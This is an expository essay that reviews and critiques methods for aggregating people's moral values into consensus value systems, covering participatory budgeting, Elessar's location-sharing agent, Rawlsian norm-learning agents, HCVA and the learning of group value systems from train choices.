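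Rawls's test is how well the worst-off person does, whereas the formula at p = infinity depends only on the largest gap in any single entry. Suppose we instead add up each resident's gaps across all 30 cells. Every resident's total distance from the all-0.5 table, the supposedly egalitarian consensus, is 30 × 0.5 = 15. Their total distance from the all-zero table is the number of ones in their own table, which is 2.8 on average. Only residents with more than 15 ones are closer to the all-0.5 table than to the all-zero table. Because the average is so low, at least four out of five residents must be further from the all-0.5 table, and probably nearly all of them are. A rule that minimised the largest total distance for any person would not have had to leave them further away.

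The Dutch priorities raise another difficulty, because positions in a ranking are not quantities. The formula assumes that the step from first place to second is as big as the step from fourth to fifth, which the residents never said. It also handles ties badly. Tied values share the higher position, so a resident who considers all five equally important has a 1 for each of them. (The average positions at p = 2 add up to 13.38, but would add up to 15 without ties.) At p = infinity the consensus puts every value at 3, so it treats them as equally important, just as this resident does. Yet the formula places the resident two positions away on every value, a total distance of 10. A resident who ranks the values strictly from first to fifth disagrees with the consensus but has a total distance of only 6.

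Comparing the values in pairs would avoid the problem with positions, and Lera-Leri and colleagues point out that the method accepts yes-or-no preferences between pairs. At p = 1, however, this brings back the problem of majority cycles, because the median of a set of yes-or-no answers is the majority's answer. If three agents ranked three values the way the agents in the bus example ranked the actions, the consensus would be a cycle. This cannot happen in the European study, which has only two values.

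The regression returns the cycle because it treats each pair separately and does not require the results to form a ranking. We could restrict the search to rankings, which would make the method the Kemeny rule when p = 1 and the weights are equal.

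## Budgets voted by citizens: combine the values or the verdicts?

In participatory budgeting, a city sets aside some money, residents propose projects, and a vote decides which to fund. The practice began in Brazil in the 1980s, and more than 10,000 such budgets existed worldwide by 2019. Few residents take part. Even in Paris, which has one of the most successful schemes, the 137,622 participants in 2023 were only about 6.5% of the population.

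*Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) proposes to correct for the missing voters with a value system that represents the whole society. A city would then weigh the votes against the society's values. A vote is a verdict, which shows what a person wants but not why. A group could combine its members' values and derive a decision from them, or it could combine the verdicts its members have already reached, and the two approaches can give opposite answers.

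### Votes and values in Barcelona and Warsaw

The evidence for the proposal comes from *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023). According to Abia and colleagues, the study showed that a budget could largely satisfy both participants and non-participants.

Serramia and colleagues assumed that the elected government represented non-participants, rather than asking them what they wanted, and inferred the government's values from its spending. Barcelona spent 2,065.6 million euros on areas that they linked to values. Social welfare received 403.2 million, giving it a weight of 0.195. Ecology had a weight of 0.119 and sport 0.014. Healthcare had only 0.012, presumably because the regional government pays for most of it.

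Each proposal then had a vote count and an alignment score, which was the total weight of the values it promoted according to the city's own categories. A computer listed every affordable set of projects that no other affordable set could beat on one total without doing worse on the other. Two rules from bargaining theory each chose a compromise from this list. The Nash rule takes the set with the highest product of total votes and total alignment. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule takes the set that comes closest to reaching the same percentage of the maximum on both. Neither result depends on the units, so nobody has to decide how many votes a unit of alignment is worth.

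The table shows the results for Sants, a district of Barcelona with 3.6 million euros to spend.

| Set of projects | Votes, % of maximum | Alignment, % of maximum | Product, to the nearest ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city's actual choice | 60.4 | 24.0 | 1,450 |
| Most votes | 100 | 86.6 | 8,660 |
| Nash | 98.2 | 90.5 | 8,890 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 90.1 | 95.2 | 8,580 |
| Most alignment | 85.9 | 100 | 8,590 |

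Across Barcelona's ten districts, the Nash rule averaged 98.3% of the maximum votes and 96.6% of the maximum alignment. Across Warsaw's eighteen districts and its city-wide budget, it averaged 97.3% and 96.5%. The other rule's averages were all between 96.7% and 97.3%.

In Sants, most of the improvement comes from choosing the set of projects with the most votes in total, without considering values. This raises alignment from 24% to 86.6%. The city had instead funded projects in order of votes, and the first four used up most of the money. The Nash rule then changes one project, replacing a "superblock" (a scheme to limit through traffic) with a pedestrianised street, which lowers the total by 378 votes. This change improves alignment only because the city had classified the superblock under ecology and the street under social welfare, on which it spends more.

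The two totals also tend to rise together. No project in the study could have a negative alignment, so adding a project never lowered either total. Alignment ignored cost, so new LED screens for 70,000 euros counted as promoting sport exactly as much as a 1.6-million-euro sports project. Sets with many cheap projects therefore do well on both measures. The study shows that a city can take its own priorities into account without losing many votes, but it does not show that non-participants were satisfied.

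A more direct way to find a community's values is to ask people to state them. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a participatory budget in which a committee set the weights itself and participants voted both individually and in groups. Using only the group votes produced a mix of projects close to the committee's weights. Combining both kinds of vote gave a balanced mix and a higher overall score on the committee's values. It is again unclear whether the committee's priorities match those of residents who did not take part.

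### Which method for which city

Abia and colleagues define a value system as a set of values with preferences among them. Each value includes its interpretation, in the form of two marks from −1 to 1 for each action in a given context, one for performing it and one for not performing it. The two marks can't both be positive. At a road accident, for example, benevolence has a high mark for helping and a low one for not helping.

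They then distinguish four choices that a city has to make.

| Choice | Options | When they recommend each |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations | Personal or shared | Personal if people differ slightly; shared if they hold opposite views or the meaning is beyond dispute |
| Exponent p | 1, infinity or in between | 1 if opinions are similar or participation is representative; infinity if minorities need special care; in between to correct uneven turnout |
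| Purpose | General or tailored | General if money is short; tailored if the decisions matter a great deal |
| Process | Calculation or deliberation | Calculation if the city has data on each person's values; deliberation if it can't afford to collect them |

These suggestions are reasoned but untested, and the advice on turnout is doubtful. Abia and colleagues suggest raising p to give poorer residents more influence, since they vote less often. But a higher p helps whoever is furthest from the consensus, rich or poor. Giving more weight to each participant from an under-represented group would address their under-representation directly.

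The advice on interpretations also needs care, because it imposes a shared meaning where people disagree most. A shorter version of the paper, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, describes a gentler option. If some people associate security with gun control and others with owning a gun, a city could treat "public security" and "personal security" as two separate values. Everyone could then accept the same marks and disagree only about priorities.

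For tailored methods, Abia and colleagues propose a principle they call minimal decision divergence. Each citizen's value system would lead to its own list of funded projects, and the consensus should be the value system whose list is closest to all the citizens' lists. This principle addresses a weakness in methods that combine interpretations and priorities separately.

### A unanimous choice reversed

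Suppose two residents compare two proposals, closing a street to cars (a) and improving street lighting (b), by their effects on safety and local trade. Resident 1 cares only about safety, and thinks the closure would make the street safer but ruin the shops. Resident 2 cares only about trade, and thinks the closure would bring in shoppers but make the street dangerous at night. Both think better lighting would help safety and trade a little. The table gives their marks for safety and trade, with the weighted score in brackets.

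| | Weights: safety / trade | a: closure | b: lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −1 (1) | 0.4 / 0.4 (0.4) |
| Resident 2 | 0 / 1 | −1 / 1 (1) | 0.4 / 0.4 (0.4) |
| Averages of weights and marks | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 (0) | 0.4 / 0.4 (0.4) |

Each resident prefers the closure to lighting, by 1 to 0.4. If the town averages the weights and the marks separately, lighting wins by 0.4 to 0. This violates weak Pareto, one of Arrow's conditions. Lighting would still win if both residents gave it only 0.01 for each value, and so preferred the closure by 1 to 0.01.

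The reversal happens because a score multiplies weights by marks, and the average of several products generally differs from the product of the averages. The difference is the covariance between weights and marks, summed over the values. For safety, resident 1's weight is 0.5 above the average and their mark for the closure is 1 above it, while resident 2 is below the average by the same amounts. Both products are 0.5, so the covariance for safety is 0.5, as it is for trade. Separate averaging leaves out both covariances, so the closure's score falls from 1 to 0. Lighting's score doesn't change because the residents agree on its marks.

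If all agents gave the same marks, or all had the same weights, the covariance would be zero and averaging could not reverse a unanimous preference. It can when people disagree about both, especially if they think an action does well on the values they care about most. That pattern is likely in the Dutch energy consultation, because the researchers inferred each resident's priorities and interpretation from the same points and written reasons. Changing the exponent would not help the two residents, because the consensus method at p = infinity returns the midpoint, which for two people is also the average.

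### Agreeing for different reasons

Mongin (2016) gives a reason to doubt that the reversal is a defect. He distinguishes people who share a preference and the reasons for it from people who share only the preference. He calls the second case spurious unanimity and argues that society has no obligation to follow it.

An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. The two residents' numbers fit this example exactly if safety and trade become "side 1 wins" and "side 2 wins", the weights become the probabilities each side gives to these outcomes, and the marks become how much each side would like them. Each side is certain of its own victory, so each scores war at 1 and peace at 0.4. Peace scores higher on the averages, and most people would accept that result here because at least one side must be wrong.

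Whether the two residents deserve the same treatment depends on what they disagree about. If they disagree about facts, such as whether the closed street would be dangerous at night, the town should find out before combining anything, perhaps by closing the street for a month. The closure might turn out to be good for both safety and trade, or bad for both. But people can also disagree about what a value means, as the agents in the bus example did about fairness. No trial would show that either side was mistaken, so there is less reason to overrule a choice on which they agree. The case for following unanimity is also stronger when people are deciding about their own interests than when they share responsibility for a decision that affects others.

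The conflict also arises under rules other than averaging. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that combine their members' beliefs and values separately. They showed that if the rule for beliefs respects unanimity and the final decision satisfies the Pareto condition, the rule for beliefs must be dictatorial, meaning that one person's probabilities always become the group's.

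Later theorists looked for ways around this result. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler modify the Pareto condition and show that the group's beliefs and values must both be weighted sums of the individual ones. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also wants the group to revise its beliefs rationally when new evidence arrives, which requires multiplying the individual probabilities instead of adding them. Under either approach, a group that wants one coherent set of beliefs and values must sometimes overrule its members' unanimous preference.

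Yes-or-no judgements lead to a similar problem, the discursive dilemma. The LessWrong post *Individual rationality needn't generalize to rational* discusses the standard example, a breach-of-contract case with three judges. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Terms broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
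| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant is not liable if the court votes on the verdict, but is liable if it votes on the two reasons and applies the law to the results. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit showed more generally that no rule treating all judges alike and all questions alike can guarantee a consistent set of answers.

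In a version with three residents, voting on the reasons overrules everybody. Suppose a project deserves money if it promotes safety, trade or health. Each resident thinks it promotes exactly one of these, and each names a different one. All three would fund the project, but two of the three reject each reason, so a town that takes a majority vote on each reason would not fund it. Majority voting on each cell produced the all-zero table for the Dutch residents in much the same way.

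One commenter on the LessWrong post objects to turning each majority into a yes or no before drawing the conclusion. The objection is fair for the judges, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the averages in the street example aren't rounded this way and still reverse the residents' choice.

### Fitting the values to the verdicts

Abia Alonso (2025), in a master's dissertation, looks for a consensus value system that stays close to people's verdicts. The dissertation compares two methods. Value-Oriented Aggregation finds the weights closest to the agents' own weights. Action-Oriented Aggregation instead finds the weights whose scores for the actions are closest to the agents' scores. Only the action-oriented method satisfies what Abia Alonso calls the Value Utility Alignment Principle, which requires the consensus to minimise the total distance between its scores and those of the agents.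 It works as follows:

1. Give each action a mark from −1 to 1 for each value. All agents share these marks.
2. Calculate each agent's score for each action, J = Σ w × v, where w is the agent's weight for a value and v is the action's mark.
3. Search all weights that are not negative and add up to 1 for those whose scores are closest to the agents' scores, using the same kind of distance, with an exponent p, as Lera-Leri and colleagues.

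(The full version also scores not performing each action.)

In Abia Alonso's small example, three agents each care about one value: individual freedom, the environment or efficient transport. The only action is commuting by car, which has marks of 1, −1 and −1. Value-Oriented Aggregation gives all three values equal weight, whatever the exponent. The action-oriented method gives these results:

| p | Weights: freedom / environment / transport | Score for commuting by car |
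|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0.50 / 0.50 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | −0.33 |
| ∞ | 0.50 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0 |

The three results are again the median, the mean and the midpoint, as in the earlier consensus method, but here they are calculated from the agents' scores. The weights are less informative. At p = 2, weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 0 also produce a score of −0.33, although they ignore transport. Abia Alonso offers a proof that the best weights are unique whenever p is above 1, but this example contradicts it. The agreement weights for the three services had the same problem.

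The dissertation also shows that averaging the weights solves both problems at p = 2, and that the two methods agree if there are only two agents or two values. Otherwise they often differ. In random problems with three agents and three values, they ranked the values in the same order 80% of the time at p = 1. With five of each, this fell to 20%. Each figure seems to come from only ten problems, and some of the differences may be due to weights that were not unique.

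That is a concern in the dissertation's test on real data, which treats 36 European countries as agents and adds liberalism and conservatism to the values and actions of the earlier European example. At p = infinity, the value-oriented and action-oriented methods give similar scores, 0.24 and 0.22 for divorce and −0.06 and −0.07 for same-sex parenthood. The weight of permissiveness differs more, at 0.22 under the value-oriented method and 0.09 under the action-oriented one. The action-oriented method puts liberalism first and religiosity third, but the same two scores, to two decimal places, also result from weights that put religiosity first (0.39 for religiosity, 0.24 for permissiveness, 0.20 for liberalism and 0.17 for conservatism).

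The method also does not solve the street example, because it assumes everyone shares the same marks. Abia Alonso defends this assumption by arguing that people who seem to interpret a value differently may have two different values in mind. This argument works for guns and security, but not for residents who make different predictions about the same street.

The dissertation suggests extending the principle to agents with different interpretations. A consensus would then have to give the closure a score of 1, because both residents did. It could do so only by marking the closure as excellent for every value that has any weight. It would therefore have to either claim that the closure is excellent for both safety and trade, which neither resident believes, or ignore one of the values completely.

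### New proposals and public reasons

For a fixed list of projects that everybody has judged, these problems are a strong reason to combine the verdicts rather than the values. But next year's proposals will be different, and a town that has combined only verdicts must hold another vote. A town with a consensus value system can rank the new proposals as soon as somebody has marked them. Abia Alonso therefore recommends the value-oriented method when the possible actions are not yet known, and the action-oriented method for closed lists such as participatory budgets.

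The European data show that weights fitted to old verdicts can be a poor guide to new ones. Suppose a new policy is marked 1 for liberalism, −1 for religiosity and 0 for the other two values. It scores 0.08 under the published action-oriented weights, so Europe approves it, but −0.19 under the alternative weights, which fit the old verdicts equally well. Averaging the agents' stated weights avoids this problem, but somebody still has to mark each new proposal, and the result can depend heavily on the category that person chooses, as the superblock in Sants shows.

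A consensus on values can also give people reasons for a decision. Serramia and colleagues point out that a government can use values to justify an investment as well as to choose it. Residents can dispute a stated priority in a way they can't dispute a vote count. In the street example, this even favours the lighting, which neither resident put first. The town can justify it by saying that it would help both safety and trade a little, which both residents accept. If the town closes the street, the only justification both would accept is that they both asked for it.

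## Fairness tested in simulated societies

In the street example, averaging weights and marks separately overruled the choice both residents had made. Elessar, a design for software agents that act on people's behalf, keeps each person's weights and marks together, so it would close the street, as both residents wanted. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) also simulated a society of phone users to test how the design's decisions treat the worst-off.

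### Who may see where Harold is

The example is an app that decides who can see its owner's location. Frank, a student, is in Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank has promised to keep his mother, Grace, informed of where he is, and he enjoys the recognition he gets from posting publicly. Harold values his privacy and has forbidden Frank to share his location publicly. The app can share Frank's location with everyone, with common friends or with Grace alone.

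Elessar chooses with VIKOR, a method related to TOPSIS. The decision matrix has a column for each value that each person holds. Frank and Harold each have four values (pleasure, privacy, recognition and security), so the matrix has eight columns.

1. In each column, find the best mark that any action earns, f*, and the worst, f⁻.
2. Compute each action's regret in that column, w × (f* − f) / (f* − f⁻), where f is its mark and w the weight. If all the actions have the same mark, the regret is 0.
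3. Add up an action's regrets to get S, and take the largest single regret to get R.
4. Rescale S and R across the actions so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and mix them: Q = k × S + (1 − k) × R.
5. Choose the action with the lowest Q. If no action is clearly ahead, choose any of those close to the lowest.

Opricovic and Tzeng (2004) explain in *Compromise solution by MCDM methods* that VIKOR and TOPSIS both look for the action closest to an ideal but normalise differently. VIKOR divides each column by its range, and TOPSIS divides it by the root of its summed squares. Unlike TOPSIS, VIKOR ignores distance from the anti-ideal, and its R term lets one very bad mark count heavily.

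The table gives the results for k = 0.5. The last two columns show the sum of each person's weighted marks, which the paper later uses to measure that person's experience.

| Share with | Frank's regret | Harold's regret | S | R | Q | Frank's utility | Harold's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
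| Grace alone | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The app shares with Grace alone. Ajmeri and colleagues call R the worst individual regret and connect it to Rawls's maximin principle, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. But R measures regret on one value of one person at a time. Sharing with Grace alone gives Frank the worst available mark on three values. His total regret is 5, but R includes only the largest part, 2. Harold's total regret under public sharing is 4, but it all falls on privacy, so R includes all of it.

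The utilities support the same conclusion. The app's choice leaves Frank worst off with 0.5, while public sharing would leave Harold worst off with 1.5. Maximin therefore favours public sharing, whereas a utilitarian should prefer sharing with Grace alone, because the total is 8 instead of 6.5. Most people would probably still side with Harold, but because he had forbidden public sharing, not because he would be worst off.

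Frank could also get his way by exaggerating. If he doubled all his weights, R would be 4 for every policy and public sharing would win on S. Like TOPSIS, VIKOR takes its extremes from the list of actions, so removing the last-placed option, common friends, would leave the other two policies tied at 0.5.

### Fifty-eight students, 580 agents

To give the simulated users realistic preferences, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men. The students described their attitudes to privacy and then chose sharing policies for situations such as a graduation ceremony, a hurricane and a visit to a bar with a fake ID. In a second round they chose again, after reading which values each policy promoted or demoted. The researchers then set numerical utilities to reflect these preferences.

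The simulation had 580 agents, ten for each student. They moved at random between eight places for 2,000 steps, and the researchers ran it three times. They compared Elessar with three other strategies:

- Primary user: follow only the preferences of the phone's owner.
- Conservative: choose the most restrictive of the policies that the people involved prefer.
- Majority: choose the policy that most of them prefer.

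The "worst" column below gives the lowest utility that anyone received in an interaction, on average. Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst experiences accumulated over a period. Higher is better in every column.

| Strategy | Mean utility | Best | Worst | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | 3.071 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Primary user | 1.226 | 3.013 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
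| Conservative | 1.065 | 3.069 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | 3.075 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Elessar roughly halved the worst-off person's loss compared with majority choice and slightly raised the mean. In three further societies, dominated by people who were cautious, conscientious or casual about privacy, it again had the best scores for the worst-off and for fairness. Its mean was lower than majority choice's only in the casual society (1.383 against 1.387). The conservative strategy did worst for the worst-off, probably because restricting access does not always protect people; someone caught in a hurricane, for example, may want everyone to know where they are.

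Elessar's R can diverge from the worst-off person's utility, as the Times Square example shows. Elessar's success on that utility was therefore not guaranteed, so it is evidence about VIKOR in this simulation. But the four columns are weaker evidence than four independent measures would be. Dividing 1 by the gap between the "best" and "worst" columns gives 0.275, 0.241, 0.216 and 0.236, which are nearly the values in the fairness column. Since the best scores hardly differ, fairness mostly repeats the result for the worst-off.

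The rival strategies were also weak. The paper equates majority choice with maximising utility, but a strategy that maximised total utility in every interaction could hardly have a lower mean than Elessar. None of the rivals directly maximised the utility of the worst-off. The comparison therefore shows that VIKOR beats three strategies that ignore the worst-off, but not how close it comes to the best possible result for them.

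Ajmeri and colleagues report that the differences in the mixed society are statistically significant, with large effects. Running more simulation steps makes such a result more certain, but the preferences still come from the same 58 students. The researchers acknowledge that self-reported attitudes may be inaccurate and the sample unrepresentative, so they tried several mixes of attitudes.

### Rules that match their measures

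A measure of fairness can favour odd outcomes. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 3 and 0 and another gives them 1 and −1. Elessar's measure rates the second as fairer, by 0.5 to 0.33, although both people are worse off. The separate score for the worst-off shows this problem, so the paper was right to report both.

In a later simulation, the rule and the measure are nearly the same. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) simulates four agents that gather berries to stay alive and can throw berries to one another. In one version, some agents have allotments where more berries grow. The researchers trained ordinary agents, which earned a reward for throwing berries, and "Rawlsian" agents, which also earned 0.4 for raising the lowest well-being in the group and lost 0.4 for passing up a chance to do so. Well-being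 means the time an agent has left to live, given its health and its supply of berries.

After 2,000 test runs with the allotments, the lowest well-being averaged 10.82 among the Rawlsian agents and 7.18 among the others. The Gini index of well-being, which is 0 under perfect equality, was 0.10 among the Rawlsian agents and 0.20 among the others. Woodgate and colleagues had lowered the Rawlsian agents' rewards for eating and foraging so that extra rewards would not make the results obvious. But these agents were trained to raise the lowest well-being, so its higher average mainly shows that the training worked.

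The other measures are more informative about the principle. Total well-being rose from 51.5 to 59.8, even though the extra reward did not target it, so helping the worst-off did not harm the group as a whole in this small world. The lowest number of berries eaten by any agent rose only from 3.79 to 4.50, which was not statistically significant, so this measure gives much weaker evidence that the worst-off agent gained.

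### Letting agents choose the principle

The designers of both simulations decided that the worst-off should matter. Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, want the agents to make that decision. They imagine a citizen who wants a hospital to treat all patients equally but wants metro stations to go wherever they benefit the most people. A designer who applied one principle to both decisions would misrepresent this citizen's values.

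The HCVA method builds on Lera-Leri and colleagues' consensus by regression and keeps their labels for the exponent p, where p = 1 is utilitarian and p = infinity is egalitarian.

1. Ask each agent how strongly it prefers each value to each other value, from 0 to 1; how far each action promotes or demotes each value, from −1 to 1; and how strongly it prefers one principle to the other, from 0 to 1.
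2. Combine the agents' preferences about principles at p = 1, then at 1.1, 1.2 and so on, until another step changes the result by less than 0.005.
3. Average all these results and select the exponent whose result is closest to the average.
4. Use that exponent to combine the agents' preferences about values and, separately, their judgements of the actions.

(The separation in step 4 means that HCVA can still reverse a unanimous choice, as in the street example.)

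The data come from the 2016 European Social Survey, with 23 countries as the agents. There are two values, following traditions and having a good time, and one action, an EU-wide social benefit scheme. Trevorrow and Ajmeri infer each country's principle from a question about whether a fair society needs small differences in living standards. They count agreement as egalitarian and disagreement as utilitarian.

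They acknowledge that the question was not designed for this purpose, and the mismatch is serious. A utilitarian may want small differences in living standards because money does more good for the poor. Someone who wants more equal incomes does not necessarily want unusual views on tradition to have extra influence over Europe's consensus.

### Ten countries out of 23

HCVA produced an exponent of p = 2.5. Its consensus is compared with those at p = 1, p = 10 (standing in for infinity), and the transition point between them, p = 2.2. The comparison also includes a consensus from *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* that accounts for several exponents at once.

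The paper measures representativeness by having each country "vote" for the consensus closest to its own value system, and it counts these votes both as first choices and as Borda points. It measures fairness by how far the countries are from the consensus and how much that distance varies, so lower numbers are better in the last two columns.

| Method | First choices | Borda points | Median distance | Variance |
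|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 4 | 27 | 0.318 | 0.016 |
| p = 10 | 1 | 18 | 0.651 | 0.016 |
| Transition point | 7 | 70 | 0.062 | 0.008 |
| Several exponents | 1 | 39 | 0.076 | 0.006 |
| HCVA | 10 | 76 | 0.114 | 0.006 |

HCVA wins both votes, but it ranks only third on median distance and ties for the lowest variance. The distance and variance results are weak support for the paper's conclusion that HCVA is fairer than its rivals. Low variance alone is also a doubtful sign of fairness, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' results for the Dutch residents showed.

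The five consensuses are also very similar. The HCVA and transition-point consensuses differ by at most about 0.01 in any entry, and all five are almost neutral on the benefit scheme. Even the consensus at p = 10 is within about 0.03 of the transition-point consensus in every entry, so the large differences in median distance must come mostly from the way the paper normalises distances. The votes can also exaggerate small differences, because a country's first choice counts fully even if its second choice is only slightly further away.

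Trevorrow and Ajmeri then replaced the countries' principles with eight invented sets. In one set, the principles were strongly aligned with each country's own values, and HCVA beat the transition point by 10 first choices to 7. In the other seven, the transition point received more first choices and more Borda points than HCVA. When all the countries were utilitarian, for example, it won by 15 first choices to 4 and by 79 Borda points to 52.

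The one success adds little to the result from the real survey, because each of the five methods got the same score in both cases. HCVA presumably chose the same exponent both times. Treating all 39,939 respondents as separate agents gave a similar but not identical pattern. With the real answers, HCVA won by 23,004 first choices to 11,119. When everyone was somewhat egalitarian, it won on first choices but narrowly lost on Borda points.

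The transition point succeeds without using any information about people's principles, but this isn't strong evidence against HCVA, because the measure ignores principles too. It is based only on how close a consensus is to the agents' values and judgements, so taking principles into account improves a method's score only if they happen to bring the consensus closer to those values. Trevorrow and Ajmeri state that HCVA does best on every measure if principles are included, but they report no figures for this. HCVA would probably do well on such a measure, because it was built to take principles into account. Neither version of the test can settle whether people's principles should count, because the choice of measure already assumes an answer.

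### Voting on how to vote

HCVA also needs a principle for combining the agents' preferences about principles. If it used p = 1 for this step, it would favour the majority's view of whether to favour the majority. Asking the agents to choose the exponent would raise the same question again, which is the regress that worried Gabriel.

HCVA addresses this in steps 2 and 3 by trying a range of exponents and taking a middle result, so that no single principle decides the outcome. Trevorrow and Ajmeri admit that this reduces the bias without removing it. A looser stopping rule would end the search earlier and lower the chosen exponent. The spacing of the exponents also matters. Equal steps in the exponent p give the range from 1 to 2 the same influence as the range from 2 to 3, but equal steps in 1/p would give the lower range three times as much influence as the higher one. Neither moral theory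 provides a reason to prefer one spacing over the other.

A worse problem arises when all the agents agree. Suppose every agent prefers egalitarianism to utilitarianism by 0.9 to 0.1. Every exponent then gives a combined preference of 0.9, so the search stops at once. Read literally, step 3 selects an exponent close to 1, the utilitarian end of the scale. A society of equally firm utilitarians would get the same exponent. The paper says the combined preferences can be mapped to a principle, but it gives no rule for turning a strong preference for equality into a high exponent. Such a rule would be easy to add, but someone would have to decide which exponent should correspond to a preference of 0.9.

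Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views cannot avoid deep moral commitments and only moves them elsewhere, often out of sight. HCVA fits that description well, because the designer no longer picks the exponent but still picks the two principles on offer, the survey question used to represent them and the range of exponents to average. A city using HCVA would still have to make those choices, but it could reasonably prefer this arrangement if it published them and let people object.

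People could also misstate their principles. A citizen who knows that her values are in the minority might call herself an egalitarian to give them more weight. Trevorrow and Ajmeri set this problem aside by assuming that everyone chooses principles behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society, though the survey's respondents did know theirs.

Neither Elessar nor HCVA seems to have had a trial in which people judged the decisions made for them. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that put people behind something like a veil. In it, Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked participants to rank principles for distributing income. Participants first tried out the principles for money, and a random draw assigned them to one of five income classes. Groups of five then had to agree unanimously on one principle, at higher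 stakes and without knowing which incomes it would produce. Afterwards, participants ranked the principles again so the researchers could see whether experience and discussion had changed their views.

A trial of HCVA could work in the same way. Participants would choose an exponent before learning how common their own values were in the group, and would then have to accept a decision based on it. Those whose values were outweighed could say whether having chosen the exponent made the result easier to accept.

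## Societies described by several value systems instead of one

HCVA lets people influence the exponent, but they must all still accept one consensus. This can fail when people judge the options in opposite ways. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues describe four friends choosing how to travel. One gives a private car 7 out of 7 for power, tradition and safety and gives car sharing 1 for each, while another gives the opposite marks.

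In a town with fifty people like the first friend and fifty like the second, every average mark is 4, so the two options tie, although nobody there thinks they are equally good. If one person changed sides, the private car would lead by 4.06 to 3.94, a gap of 0.12, while each person's own marks would still differ by 6. Changing the exponent p would not help the evenly divided town, because no value of p singles out either side's marks.

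Two recent lines of work describe a society by several value systems, one for each group of like-minded agents. One learns the groups from people's choices. In the other, agents form the groups themselves by moving towards others with similar views.

### Learning the groups from choices

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) use pairwise choices, such as which of two trains a passenger would take, so nobody has to give numerical marks. Their method assumes that the whole society shares one interpretation of each value and that groups differ only in their priorities. The researchers argue that people who grow up in the same society mostly learn the same meanings, but concede that this may not hold in multicultural societies.

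Adding groups does not help if the assumption is wrong. In the bus example, agents 1 and 2 mark the electric buses above the new route on both fairness and sustainability, so no weighting of their marks can put the new route ahead, the order agent 3 prefers. If those marks became the shared interpretation, even a group containing only agent 3 could match at most one of agent 3's three pairwise preferences.

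The shared interpretation gives every option a score for each value. A group's overall score for an option is the weighted sum of these scores, and the method predicts that members will choose the option with the higher total. Three measures, all between 0 and 1, describe how well this works:

- Coherence is the share of agents' judgements about single values (which train is more comfortable, for example) that the shared interpretation reproduces.
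- Representativeness is the share of an agent's overall choices that its group's value system reproduces, averaged over all agents. It measures the fit within groups.
- Conciseness measures the separation between groups. For each pair of groups, it takes the share of comparisons on which their value systems disagree, and then keeps the lowest of these shares.

The method looks for the groups and weights that maximise

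conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

among interpretations with the highest possible coherence. The ratio adapts the Dunn index, a standard measure in cluster analysis. It rewards groups that fit their members well and differ clearly from one another.

The interpretation and the weights have to be learned together. Suppose a passenger ranks three trains, from best to worst, as 1, 3, 2 for speed, 2, 3, 1 for comfort and 1, 2, 3 overall. Giving trains 1, 2 and 3 speed and comfort scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) respects the first two rankings, and weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for comfort then produce the overall ranking. Changing the third train's scores to (0.3, 0.7) still respects the first two rankings, but no weights can then produce the overall one. Train 1 beats train 2 only if speed has the larger weight, and train 2 beats train 3 only if comfort does. A method that fixed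 the scores before looking at the overall choices could easily pick the second set, which no weights can fit to those choices.

The algorithm therefore alternates between groups and scores:

1. Start with a trial interpretation and trial weights for each group, up to a maximum number of groups that the user sets.
2. Assign each agent to the group whose value system best reproduces its choices.
3. Adjust the weights and the shared interpretation to make the observed choices more probable. The probability of choosing option a over option b is exp(S(a)) / (exp(S(a)) + exp(S(b))), where S is the group's overall score.
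4. If coherence for a value falls below the best level so far, increase the penalty for getting that value wrong.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Occasionally add or remove a group, move some agents at random or disturb the numbers, and keep the best solutions.

Alternating between steps 2 and 3 is called expectation-maximisation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues took it from *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which used it to learn several scoring functions from people with different preferences.

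### Three groups of Swiss train passengers

The test data come from 388 people in Switzerland, who each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

The researchers also defined the values themselves. A faster route counted as more time-efficient, a cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and one with both fewer changes and a shorter headway as more comfortable. In the main experiments coherence reached 100%, which shows that the algorithm learned these definitions. Nobody asked the passengers how they understood the values, so it is unknown whether they share the definitions.

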